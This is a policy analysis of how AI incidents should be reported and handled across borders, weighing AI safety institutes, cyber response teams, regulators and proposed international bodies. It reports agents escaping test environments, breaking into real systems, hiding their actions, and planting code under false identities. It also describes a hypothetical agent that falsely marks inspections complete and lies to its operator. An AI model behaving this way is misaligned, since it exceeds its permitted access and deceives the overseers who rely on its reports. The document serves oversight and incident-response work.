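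Pooling reports could also reveal patterns that a single company or country would miss. In May 2026 METR published a review of 44 incidents in which agents from major developers had acted against their users' intentions, some by escaping from test environments and some by hiding what they had done. More cases surfaced over the summer. OpenAI disclosed that a misconfigured environment in tests run by Irregular, a security company, had let models reach the internet, and that GPT-5.6 Sol had exploited a real website as if it were part of the exercise. A central collection of near misses could have prompted other testers to check their network settings. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes shared incident reporting as a common interest of countries and companies, and compares it to rival aircraft manufacturers pooling accident data.

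Small states would probably gain the most. Kenya is the only African member of the Network, and *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) proposes a single institute for the continent to test locally developed models and study regional risks. A similar institute could sit in the Network on behalf of countries that will never have their own testing laboratory. The EU already represents its member states this way. When OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki, for example, Germany had no seat of its own in the Network, but the EU's AI Office did.

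### From shared definitions to a rapid response network

The early proposals were modest. *AI Safety Institutes*, published on the OECD's policy website OECD.AI soon after governments announced the Network in May 2024, envisaged the Network monitoring AI safety incidents around the world. It also listed the difficulties: information about models is often commercially sensitive, the institutes have different legal mandates, and some countries lack the technical capacity to assess advanced models.

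*Safer together*, a second OECD.AI article, contains the core of the hub proposal. It draws on a report by The Future Society, a policy non-profit, and was published shortly before the Network's first meeting in November 2024. The article recommends that the Network establish protocols for data-sharing, joint evaluations and emergency communication, so that members can respond quickly when an AI system fails or is breached. It also suggests that some institutes could specialise in incident response while others concentrate on safety testing, which would reduce competition for scarce staff. The article does not name candidates, but France's INESIA would be an obvious candidate for incident response, because the national cyber agency is among its members.

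The article also warns that if institutes specialise and rely on one another for critical work, a political shift or diplomatic quarrel could cut them off from it. Seven months after the Network's first meeting, the US government renamed its institute and changed its purpose. The American centre stayed in the Network, but a partner that had handed it all its incident work would have had reason to worry about whether that work would continue.

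Someone would also have to answer the telephone. *Safer together* compares three kinds of secretariat:

| Secretariat | Main benefit | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Rotates among members | Shares influence and workload | Priorities shift and knowledge gets lost at each handover |
| Stays in one country | Stable, with established contacts | Other members may suspect bias |
| Sits within a body such as the UN or OECD | Includes countries without institutes | Slow procedures and weaker ties to developers |

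The paper addresses the Network's general business rather than incidents. For incidents, rotation looks like the worst choice, since developers and victims need a fixed contact point. An intergovernmental secretariat would be too slow for warnings about stolen credentials, though it might suit a careful annual review. The remaining option is a permanent office in one country, which would raise suspicions of bias, especially if the developer whose agent caused the incident were based there.

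Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) were more cautious. In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), they proposed that the Network choose work that is urgent, suits the institutes' skills and benefits from collaboration. One of their examples was shared definitions of incidents, which they classed, along with testing software and lessons about setting up an institute, as information that institutes can exchange at very low risk.

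They were less sure about test results. Some results touch on national security, and developers may be less willing to let an institute test their models if they know it will pass the findings on. The authors still suggested that a more developed Network could include a clearing house for information, with secure channels like those that national financial intelligence units use to exchange information about suspicious money. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) examines the separate question of which findings the UK and US institutes should share.

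A 2024 Oxford workshop gives the hub proposal only indirect support. Ziosi and colleagues report that participants saw a role for institutes in evaluating models, developing standards and coordinating third parties, and possibly a role for a network in coordinating this work internationally. Their summary covers information-sharing and classified material but does not mention incidents. A body that already coordinates outside testers could plausibly coordinate outside investigators too, but the participants do not seem to have proposed this.

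The most ambitious version came after Grok, the chatbot made by the American company xAI, began generating thousands of sexualised images an hour of real people without their consent in December 2025, including some of minors. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* (2026) proposes a standing Rapid Response Network of institutes. When an AI system caused harm across a border, each institute would have to share its data on the incident with the others within 48 hours. Separate agreements between governments would oblige regulators to respond to one another's notifications as far as their domestic powers allow. The paper argues that countries could activate these agreements within months, whereas a new treaty body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency might take a decade to ratify.

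Grok is a poor example for this purpose because governments already knew which company was responsible and what its product was doing. Within days, Indonesia and Malaysia had banned the chatbot, Britain's communications regulator had opened an investigation and the European Commission had ordered X, the platform that hosts Grok, to preserve its documents. But these governments had no power to stop the product outside their own borders, and xAI blocked the images only where they were illegal. Most institutes can't stop a product anywhere, so exchanging data faster among them would have changed little. Just Security also proposes agreements between regulators alongside the institutes' network, and these fit the case better.

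The attack on Hugging Face fits the institutes' half of the proposal better, since for several days the victim did not know whose agents had broken in. A 48-hour rule would still have helped only if someone had first told an institute. The proposed membership would also take some negotiating, because the article's list includes India and China, which do not belong to the Network, and leaves out members Australia, France, Kenya and South Korea.

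### What the Network's members have agreed to do

The Network's founding text mentions incidents. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, ten countries and the EU issued the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which the UK government published. The signatories share an intent to take steps towards a common scientific understanding of AI safety. These steps "may include" sharing information about models, creating evaluations together and "the monitoring of AI harms and safety incidents". The statement does not require any of these steps or make anyone responsible for the monitoring. Gina Raimondo, then US Commerce Secretary, announced the Network at the same summit, as TIME reported.

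Germany and Italy signed the statement but did not become members in their own right. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that in September 2024 the US government confirmed Kenya as the final member. The network has had the same ten members ever since.

They first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States in the chair. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network*, a fact sheet on the meeting, quotes their mission statement, which describes the Network as "a forum that brings together technical expertise from around the world". The members chose four priority areas:

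- research on AI safety
- best practices for testing and evaluating models
- common approaches to matters such as interpreting test results
- global inclusion and information sharing

Incidents are not on the list. On a generous reading, they could fall under information sharing, but the members' first projects dealt with other topics. Governments and charities committed more than $11 million to research on synthetic content, such as faked images and voices. The members also agreed that assessments of a model's risks should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, iterative and reproducible, and should involve many stakeholders.

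Before the meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes had led the Network's first joint test. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general academic knowledge, performance in several languages and "closed-domain" hallucinations, which are false statements about material the model has been given to work from. The exercise was intended to learn about testing methods and was a pilot for a broader one before the Paris summit of February 2025. The main lesson was that small differences in method, and in how testers optimise a model's performance, can change the results.

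This finding matters for incident work because if institutes can get different results from the same model on a planned test, they could easily disagree about whether a model tends to break out of its test environment. If investigators in London reproduced an agent's behaviour and investigators in Seoul could not, nobody could tell without a common method whether the behaviour was rare or the two teams had set up their tests differently.

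In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and gave the Network its present name, which no longer contains the word "safety". The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced that the members would "re-double their shared focus" on the science of measurement, and that Britain would become Network Coordinator. As Coordinator, Britain helps shape the members' work on rigorous measurement, but the announcement does not give Britain or the Network any task in an incident.

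AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* summarises eight areas of agreement from the discussions in San Diego. The members agreed, among other things, that evaluators should define what they are testing for, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and state how uncertain their results are. They left open how much evaluators should disclose and how they should test a whole AI system, such as an agent, as opposed to the model inside it.

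The Network's first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, appeared in July 2026, the month of the attack on Hugging Face. It advises third-party evaluators, which are organisations that test models they did not build. It covers automated tests, in which software grades the answers, and mostly those that measure what a model can do. It excludes tests of agents, tests of safeguards, the interpretation of results, and propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. It notes that many of its recommendations also apply to agents and refers readers to guidance elsewhere. Still, it does not cover what a hub for incidents like those of 2026 would mostly need to know, which is how agents behave and how likely they are to repeat that behaviour.

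The members are moving towards this subject. They discussed how hard it is to evaluate agents at their Seoul meeting that summer, and their next guidance will focus particularly on agents' capabilities, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Singapore's institute has written about how to test whole systems in realistic conditions. Canada's has argued for being as open as possible about methods, except for details that could help someone build a weapon or bypass a safeguard. Both papers would help people design an incident hub, although neither institute wrote for that purpose.

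### Whether common measurement is enough

Critics of the hub proposal can therefore object that the Network has been moving away from the role. Its members mentioned incidents once, in a list of optional steps, and have since narrowed their work to measurement. Supporters can reasonably reply that a hub needs this work first, because incident reports from different countries are of little use unless people can compare them, and comparison depends on common measurement.

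AISI's own incident supports the reply. Agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%, but the institute had deliberately given them internet access and disabled some safeguards. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* warns against reading the figures as a rate for commercial products. If another institute reported 2 cases in 100 runs, the difference could come from the model, the task, the safeguards or the internet connection. The Network's guidance asks evaluators to record most of these details, including whether safeguards were on or off, which version of the model they tested and which provider supplied it. With those records, the institutes could meaningfully compare the two figures.

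Research on incident reporting also supports the reply. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) designed eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response and tried them on ten documented cases. The criteria marked five cases for international coordination and two for an alert to other countries, and ruled out three. They worked well for sudden, severe events in which AI's role was clear, such as a state-sponsored espionage campaign, but less well where harm built up from many small events. The researchers concluded that any rule for raising the alarm depends on agreed definitions and on data that somebody holds. If either is missing, the rule fails without anyone noticing.

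They give the example of OpenAI, which estimates how many users show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, and Anthropic, which measures conversations with "disempowerment potential". The categories overlap, but nobody can add the figures together. Banks once had a similar problem with operational losses, which supervisors could monitor properly only after banks agreed on common categories and reported them consistently. In its report on the 2025 Athens Roundtable, The Future Society (2026) also lists inconsistent definitions of "AI incidents" among the main obstacles, and adds that the capacity to respond exists only on paper.

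The reply is only partial, however. Eurasia Review suggests that a portable record of an incident or near miss should cover the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, the containment and the effects. The Network's guidance helps much more with some of these than with others.

| Part of the record | What the guidance offers | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | Notes on each test's purpose, prompts and settings | Instructions to agents outside tests |
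| Boundary crossed | Nothing specific | Agreed terms for limits on tools, accounts and outside contacts |
| Evidence | Full logs, with model version and provider | The victim's logs and rules for preserving them |
| Containment | Advice to isolate tests and switch off unneeded internet access | A timeline of who shut down what |
| Effects | Nothing | An agreed scale of severity |

The guidance is strongest on what happens inside a test, because it was written for testing. The missing parts mostly concern the victim, the damage and the response. Better tests of models will not produce terms for these, but institutes could agree on them, and the proposal by Adan and colleagues for shared definitions would be a sensible place to start.

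Gomez and colleagues found that under both the EU's AI Act and California's law on frontier models, developers mostly have to report only after actual harm has occurred. The only clear exception among the provisions they examined was a Californian rule about models that use deceptive techniques to subvert their developer's controls. A hub that relied on legally required reports would therefore not learn of most near misses, however well its members agreed on measurement. It would need voluntary reports or new laws.

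The Network could make reports comparable by writing a standard incident form, and leave cyber agencies, regulators or a new organisation to collect the completed copies. Common measurement is therefore a strong argument for involving the Network in designing incident reports and analysing agents' behaviour, but a much weaker one for alerting the Network first, because receiving first alerts depends on speed and a reliable contact point.

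To take that call, the Network would need to be organised differently. Adan and colleagues described it in 2024 as a gathering of various entities rather than an entity itself. It has since acquired a coordinator and a guidance document, but its members have not announced an incident desk, a duty roster or a rule that obliges one institute to alert another. The members could start without a treaty. Each institute could name a contact for incidents, the members could agree on a short form based on the five parts above, and Britain, as coordinator, could keep the list of contacts. They already have the Seoul Statement to cite. The American centre would have to agree to take part, however, because without it the other nine would be exchanging reports about mostly American models with no colleague in the country where the developers keep their records.

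## The case for cyber agencies and regulators in the lead, with institutes as advisers

The main alternative to an institute-led hub would have cyber agencies handle cross-border incidents, leave enforcement to regulators, and have the institutes advise both on how models behave. Cyber agencies already have the duty rosters and contact lists that the Network lacks. Many answer calls at night and at weekends, and they have long-standing arrangements for passing confidential warnings to their counterparts abroad.

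### What cyber agencies and regulators offer

Richard Horne, chief executive of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the agency handles four nationally significant incidents a week (The Record, *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week*, 2026). The UK government says the number of such incidents more than doubled in 2025. Staff with that workload have often had to decide whether to disconnect a hospital's server, whom to call at a cloud company and when to warn other possible targets, which are decisions institute researchers rarely make.

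Much of the urgent work after the July attack was ordinary security work. Hugging Face contained the break-in before it knew whose agents were responsible, and it would have done the same if the intruder had been human. On the first day, a victim probably needs expertise in intrusions more than in AI models.

Regulators can demand answers that an advisory institute could only ask for. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the EU AI Office accounts of their agents' break-ins, but the Office found the accounts insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 被欧盟调查，若认定违反 AI 法案最高罚全球 3% 营业额*.

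Cyber agencies usually can't fine anyone either, and some limit what they share with the bodies that can. In 2023 the NCSC and Britain's data protection regulator agreed that the NCSC would not pass on information an organisation had given it in confidence without first seeking that organisation's consent. A company can therefore ask the NCSC for help with a breach without automatically giving the regulator a case against it.

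### Whether policing would cost an institute its access

The same reasoning is the main argument for keeping institutes out of enforcement. Developers voluntarily let Britain's AISI test unreleased models. If AISI's findings could lead to a fine, a developer's lawyers would want to check what its engineers told the institute, and the developer might give AISI access to a model later, for a shorter time or with fewer records. AISI would then know less about the next model when an incident happened.

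Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, has called the country's access to models before release "really, really unique", according to ITPro's *Reports*. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported that in August 2026 he defended voluntary testing but did not rule out legislation. Because he values that access so highly, he has an obvious reason to give the job of punishing developers to another body.

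There is little evidence so far that an institute would lose access to models if it policed developers. AISI has never fined a developer, yet it had trouble getting models in September 2026, when President Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their latest ones with British testers until American testing was complete. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* describes the request. The Trump administration lifted the block on 11 October, according to a Reuters report published by the broadcaster CNA.

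The EU AI Office can fine developers, yet it waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* links that delay to American export control orders. In both cases the US government created the obstacle, and neither case suggests that a developer was punishing an institute for being too strict.

A law requiring pre-release testing would partly solve the problem, because developers could no longer withdraw their models at will. But they could still do the minimum, for example by supplying a model without the engineers who know how to get the best performance out of it. The argument is therefore strongest for informal help that is hard to specify in law, such as a frank phone call about a strange test result.

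### How an alert crosses a border

Most countries have a national computer emergency response team (CERT), or computer security incident response team (CSIRT). These teams receive reports of security incidents, help the organisations affected and warn others. Each is also its country's contact point, so a team abroad does not have to work out which ministry, police force or company to call.

These teams know one another through several networks. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), founded in 1990, has hundreds of members in governments, companies and universities. Existing members vouch for new ones. FIRST gives members a directory of emergency contacts but does not direct their work. APCERT, founded in 2003, connects teams in the Asia-Pacific region and runs an annual drill in which they practise handling an attack together.

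EU law establishes a network of computer security incident response teams (CSIRTs). It includes the member states' national teams and the team that protects the EU's institutions, and the EU's cybersecurity agency provides its secretariat. EU law also requires many operators of essential services to send an early warning within 24 hours of discovering a significant incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. If the incident affects other member states, the authorities must tell them.

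Teams around the world use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of marks that FIRST maintains, to show how widely a warning may be shared. The sender chooses the mark, and the recipient has to ask the sender before sharing the warning more widely than the mark allows.

| Mark | Who may see the warning |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the individuals who received it |
| Amber+Strict | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
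| Amber | The same people, plus the organisation's clients who need to know |
| Green | The recipient's wider professional community, but not the public |
| Clear | Anyone |

The marks are a convention without legal force, but a team that ignores them risks receiving fewer warnings in future. That risk has been enough to make the system useful.

Suppose a software company in Lyon discovers that an intruder has used a stolen password to copy its files to a rented server in Osaka. The company calls CERT-FR, the French cyber agency's response team. CERT-FR helps the company lock the account and sends an encrypted message to JPCERT/CC, the Japanese coordination centre. The message contains the server's address, the times of the transfers and a digital fingerprint of the intruder's software. In it, CERT-FR asks JPCERT/CC to have the server taken offline and its contents preserved. CERT-FR marks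 the message Amber and leaves out the company's name.

JPCERT/CC cannot order the hosting company to do anything, but it knows whom to call there. The hosting company suspends the server, saves a copy and finds files that mention an AI developer in California. JPCERT/CC wants to alert CISA, the American cyber agency, but it may not forward the French message, which is marked Amber, without CERT-FR's permission. It asks, and CERT-FR agrees. CISA calls the developer. Meanwhile, CERT-FR sends a shorter version, marked Green, to the other European teams so that they can search their own networks for the same address and software.

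All this could happen within a day, without a new treaty or organisation. A similar exchange might have helped in July, after Hugging Face's investigation found an OpenAI hostname, because a national team could have asked OpenAI about it. But the messages in the Lyon case would not include the agent's reason for wanting the files. Standard alerts describe the intruder's addresses, tools and methods, because other defenders can look for those.

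### How prepared countries are to exchange AI warnings

These networks were built for ordinary cyberattacks, and many countries have not yet extended them to AI. The best comparison comes from *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report that the Beijing-based World Internet Conference published in November. Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge co-led the report.

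The researchers examined 24 countries, including every country in the Network except Kenya. They used public information to answer 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, then combined the answers into grades on 22 indicators, from S (the highest) through A, B and C to D. Laws and institutions counted if they existed by 31 August 2026, while exercises, joint warnings and other actions had to date from January 2024 or later. The report treats an S or an A as a sign of "relatively stable arrangements".

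One indicator covers notification, case sharing and joint exercises across borders. It has the following criteria:

| Grade | What a country needs |
|---|---|
| S | An information-sharing agreement that covers AI, a joint notice or guidance on AI safety or security, and a multinational exercise with an AI scenario |
| A | The exercise and either the agreement or the joint notice |
| B | Any one of the three |
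| C | Only a national response team that belongs to FIRST, APCERT or a similar body |
| D | None of these |

Seven of the 24 countries received one of the top two grades, S or A. Six did so for incident reporting and sharing near misses, and about 40% for emergency response and later review, compared with 14 countries for taking part in international discussions and standards work. The report concludes that cooperation still centres on dialogue and that routine information sharing and joint exercises are at an early stage.

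The 17 countries may still be able to pass on a warning about an AI agent, because these results cover only rules and channels that explicitly mention AI. A national team that exchanges cyber warnings every day gets a C if none of its agreements, notices or exercises cover AI, even though it would probably have passed on the Lyon alert without trouble.

The indicator can also make a country look better prepared than it is. It counts joint guidance the same way as a joint warning, so the advice on adopting AI agents that five countries' cyber agencies issued in May 2026 would meet one of the criteria, even though it did not warn of an incident. Exercises matter most in the grading, since a country with both an agreement and joint notices still gets a B if it has never held an exercise. That seems sensible, because an exercise is the only one of the three that tests whether anyone responds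 to a call.

The researchers answered "no" wherever they found no public evidence of an arrangement, but they warn that one may still exist. Cyber agencies do not publish all their work with allies, so the true number could be higher than seven. The researchers also decline to combine the grades into a ranking of countries.

Supporters of cyber agencies can reasonably argue that adding AI scenarios to existing drills is cheaper than building a new hub. But most of these countries have not done so, at least in public, despite belonging to FIRST or APCERT. The World Internet Conference recommends specialist contact points in each country, agreed deadlines for responding and joint exercises like those in public health. Under its proposal, governments would coordinate the response, while specialist evaluation bodies would test models and help judge how severe an incident is. This is close to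 the division of labour that supporters of cyber agencies want.

### Britain's work on agent incidents

In October 2026 the British government announced that it was working with the NCSC and AISI on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents (Tech.eu). It said serious incidents of this kind could move faster and have a wider impact than existing response arrangements can handle (Qazinform, *UK government raises concerns over autonomous AI agents*). In a speech at Imperial College London, after an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government website, Narayan said the work would look in particular at how to contain incidents and support those affected (quoted in Professional Security, *Minister on AI, comment*).

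The NCSC already contains incidents and supports victims. It had also begun to treat AI agents as a security problem in their own right. In August it warned that agents can act in unintended or unsanctioned ways, and advised organisations to limit their access, monitor them and keep the ability to shut them down, according to MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026). UK Defence Journal reported that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, has spoken of models' "human-like deceptive behaviour on the open internet".

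AISI, by contrast, has no obvious way to hear about incidents from the organisations affected. In March 2026 a member of Parliament asked what mechanisms AISI had for systematically getting information about incidents involving autonomous systems in critical national infrastructure. The minister's written answer, Narayan's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), cites AISI's collaboration with developers and the insights it shares with government departments, but does not name a reporting channel.

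ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that ministers are considering how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. The government may set up a way to do this through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was before the House of Lords in October. If it does, the reports would probably go first to cyber agencies and sector regulators, and AISI would depend on them to pass the reports on.

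Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute told ITPro that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. She said that even incident reporting was only under consideration and might apply only to operators of essential services. If so, the NCSC would receive evidence from victims but would still rely on developers to share theirs voluntarily.

### The EU's claim that its rules are enough

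The EU has gone further towards putting a regulator in charge. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, told Reuters on 9 October that the AI Act is enough to address the risks from rogue AI systems, according to CNA. Days later, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' break-ins.

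Whether she is right depends partly on how far the Act's exemption for research and testing reaches. Most of the known break-ins of 2026 began in tests, and some legal experts believe the Act does not cover them. A Commission official replied that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, which quotes the reply, such a broad reading could lead to legal disputes with the companies.

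The New Indian Express reports that four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, one of the Act's lead negotiators, agree with the legal experts. If they are right, the AI Office loses its main advantage over an institute in the kind of case that started this debate. The Office could still ask for information, but a developer would have a good argument for refusing.

Google announced on 18 September that a Gemini model had entered three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, as Soares (2026) reported in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*. The model had found information online and guessed credentials that it treated as within the test's scope. The Act would apply under the Commission's reading if the model's actions affected the EU market, but the critics' reading would exclude the test wherever the three companies were.

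Virkkunen's claim also concerns the rules on developers, which are only part of what a hub would need. A formal request can establish months later what a company did, and a fine may make the company more careful. But a response team in another country may need to know the same night which server to disconnect. The CSIRTs network can provide that information, while requests and fines can't, so the EU's version of this approach needs the AI Office and the cyber teams to work together.

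Outside experts already advise the EU's regulator. A scientific panel that includes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supports the Office's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Punto Informatico. The Office has about 125 staff, and Benifei told the news agency AFP that this was nowhere near enough for the risks. Virkkunen has said that models are becoming harder to assess and that the work takes expertise and time. When the Commission sent safety questions to about ten developers, it included guidance on how outsiders should evaluate their models, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. A regulator that leads on incidents therefore needs much of the knowledge that institutes have.

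### An incident with no intruder

Ordinary security monitoring can catch some agents that misbehave without being told to, as it did in AISI's own July incident. One of the agents had tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, Eurasia Review reported. A cyber agency would recognise most of this, since human attackers also plant malicious code and invent identities.

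It would have more trouble with an agent that never leaves its own network. Suppose a British water company uses an agent, built on an American model, to schedule pump inspections and confirm that they took place. The agent has its own account and may edit the maintenance records. It starts marking late inspections as complete, which helps it meet its target. When a manager asks, it falsely claims to have read the engineers' reports. Nobody has stolen a password, and the software has no flaw that a patch could fix.

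An engineer eventually notices a pump that nobody has inspected, and the company calls the NCSC. The response team finds that a legitimate account has been editing records it has permission to edit. As Eurasia Review points out, permission to use a tool does not mean the task authorises every use of it, but access logs record only the permission. The team can still help the company suspend the account, save the logs and list every record the agent changed. It might then reasonably conclude that the company has a management problem and return to the four major incidents it is handling that week.

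The cyber agency would probably not find out whether the model had deceived its operators or made a mistake, or whether other customers should worry. The agent might have misread the reports, a faulty tool might have shown the inspections as complete, or the model might have learned in training that claiming success earns a reward. Each explanation requires a different fix, and only the last would be a reason to suspect the model wherever it is used.

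An institute could investigate by giving the same version of the model a copy of the task and changing one condition at a time. It could remove the target, tell the model that a person will check its answers, or give it a report of a failed inspection. If the false claims appeared mainly when there was a target and nobody was checking, a simple reading error would be a much less likely explanation. Operators would then know when to distrust the model, although the result would not prove what it "intended".

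This work takes many runs. If the water company's agent lied in 8% of runs, about the rate of unsanctioned action in AISI's July tests, and each run were independent, a response team that ran the task five times would see nothing wrong about 65% of the time and could easily conclude that the model was safe. With 50 runs, the chance of missing the behaviour would fall to about 1%.

AISI might also already know something about how the model behaves. In his March answer, Narayan said that AISI was researching how models could evade human control and how prone they are to misaligned actions, or those that conflict with what their operators want. If AISI staff had seen the same model make false claims before its release, the NCSC would know to check the agent's other work.

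The institute would also have to write most of the warning for other countries, because there would be no hostile address or software fingerprint to list. A useful alert would name the model version, describe the conditions in which it makes false claims and include a test that others could run. It would advise operators to check the agent's work against records that the agent can't edit. The NCSC could then mark the alert Amber or Green and send it through its usual contacts. A regulator could also use the findings to decide which training and testing records to demand from the developer.

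The weakness of this arrangement is that an adviser can help only if somebody asks. A response team that sees no intrusion may close the case before AISI hears of it. The government could reduce that risk by adding questions to every incident form about whether an AI agent took the action and whether anyone had instructed it to, and by sending AISI every report of an agent acting without instructions. But many victims would not know the answers, and the water company would never have filled in the form if the engineer had not looked at the pump.

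## The case for a new international body, direct government channels or an industry exchange

Some scientists, governments and companies want to share incident reports without relying on the institutes or the cyber agencies' networks. They have proposed a new international body, direct lines between governments, and an exchange run by companies. Supporters of a new body think nobody has the authority to set rules for every developer. Governments that want direct lines worry that one country might mistake another's accident for an attack. The companies behind the exchange want to compare failures confidentially and without blame.

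### A new international body

On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to oversee advanced AI models that can carry out cyberattacks. According to CNA, the body would set industry-wide containment standards, oversee incident reporting and keep a registry of significant security incidents, which the scientists said should eventually become public. They argued that voluntary industry commitments are not enough, so they presumably want reporting to be compulsory.

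If it drew on developers' own reports, such a registry could contain much more than the OECD's public database, which relies on news reports. It could record which model was involved and what went wrong, and include incidents that never reached the press. Delaying publication would give companies time to repair the flaws.

The scientists want frontier models to start out under independent oversight and air-gapped, meaning on machines with no connection to outside networks. They ask every organisation that develops or tests models with cyber capabilities to adopt strict containment immediately, while governments work on a formal regime. That request covers the institutes too, and they would have to follow the rules they helped write. Under the proposed standards, Britain's AISI would probably have had to justify the internet access it gave agents in its July evaluation, or run the evaluation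 without it.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He argues that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures rather than existential risks from AI. The signatories partly agree with him about the causes. Lowyat.NET's *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes their description of some incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", which stronger test environments could have prevented. If poor engineering is the problem, containment standards are a sensible remedy. LeCun's argument is a stronger objection to creating an international body for this purpose than to the standards themselves, since national authorities could enforce ordinary security rules.

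Political leaders had made a broader appeal three weeks earlier. On 21 September, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its first 22 signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission. They included leaders from five of the Network's ten members (Australia, Canada, the EU, Kenya and Singapore).

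The leaders ask companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access. They ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They also ask UN member states to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

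The Call therefore makes incident reporting a task for governments and does not explicitly assign it to the new institution. The institution would convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold, whether or not the model has caused harm. A model below the threshold could still cause a serious incident, for example if someone gave a moderately capable agent a password it should not have. The scientists' proposal is much closer to an incident hub.

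The Call also leaves most of the design for later. It is not binding, creates no agency and specifies no thresholds, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman"*, which relays an interview with Politico, reports that Stubb personally preferred a body within the UN resembling the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). But he wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the idea merely because the UN was involved. Støre hoped that the G7 and the G20, which he considers more focused than the UN, would take it up.

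G7 ministers have discussed a technology stability board. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up in 2009 after the financial crisis. That board brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, which agree on common standards and review one another's progress. It cannot make binding law or fine a bank. A similar board for AI could agree on what developers must report, and each member would then write that requirement into its own law. It would be poorly suited to receiving urgent warnings unless it also had a duty desk.

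American opposition is the most immediate obstacle to any of these bodies. On 19 November Trump told a summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation of AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Other countries could start a body without the United States, but most of the developers involved in the incidents of 2026 are American. The body could collect reports from victims, but would have to rely on developers to volunteer any other information.

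Even if every country joined, the body would need people who can test models. Inspectors could check whether a test machine has a network cable, but it takes more specialised work to find out whether an agent can escape through an approved software download, or whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. The institutes already employ people who do this. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the Call and encouraged AI safety institutes to engage with the UN's scientific panel on AI, which had just published a brief on the loss of human control, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

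### A line between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China are exploring a narrower arrangement. After meeting China's chief trade negotiator, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters that the US had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. Bessent did not explain how the system would work, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

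The two governments announced an agreement within a week. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are nearly identical. In the American version, the countries agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", while the Chinese version has "AI" in place of "SI". The Americans promised the next round of talks "by" November and the Chinese "in" November. Neither passage defines an incident or repeats Bessent's condition about national security.

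China's Ministry of Commerce said on 28 September that Bessent and He would set up the AI dialogue under the existing trade consultations, and that the two sides had already held a first session on the risks and benefits of AI, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. These officials meet regularly and have their leaders' attention. But the US Treasury does not house CAISI, the American institute, so someone would have to bring in technical staff when an alert arrived.

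In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described the line as a direct channel for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, the public statements still did not cover who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

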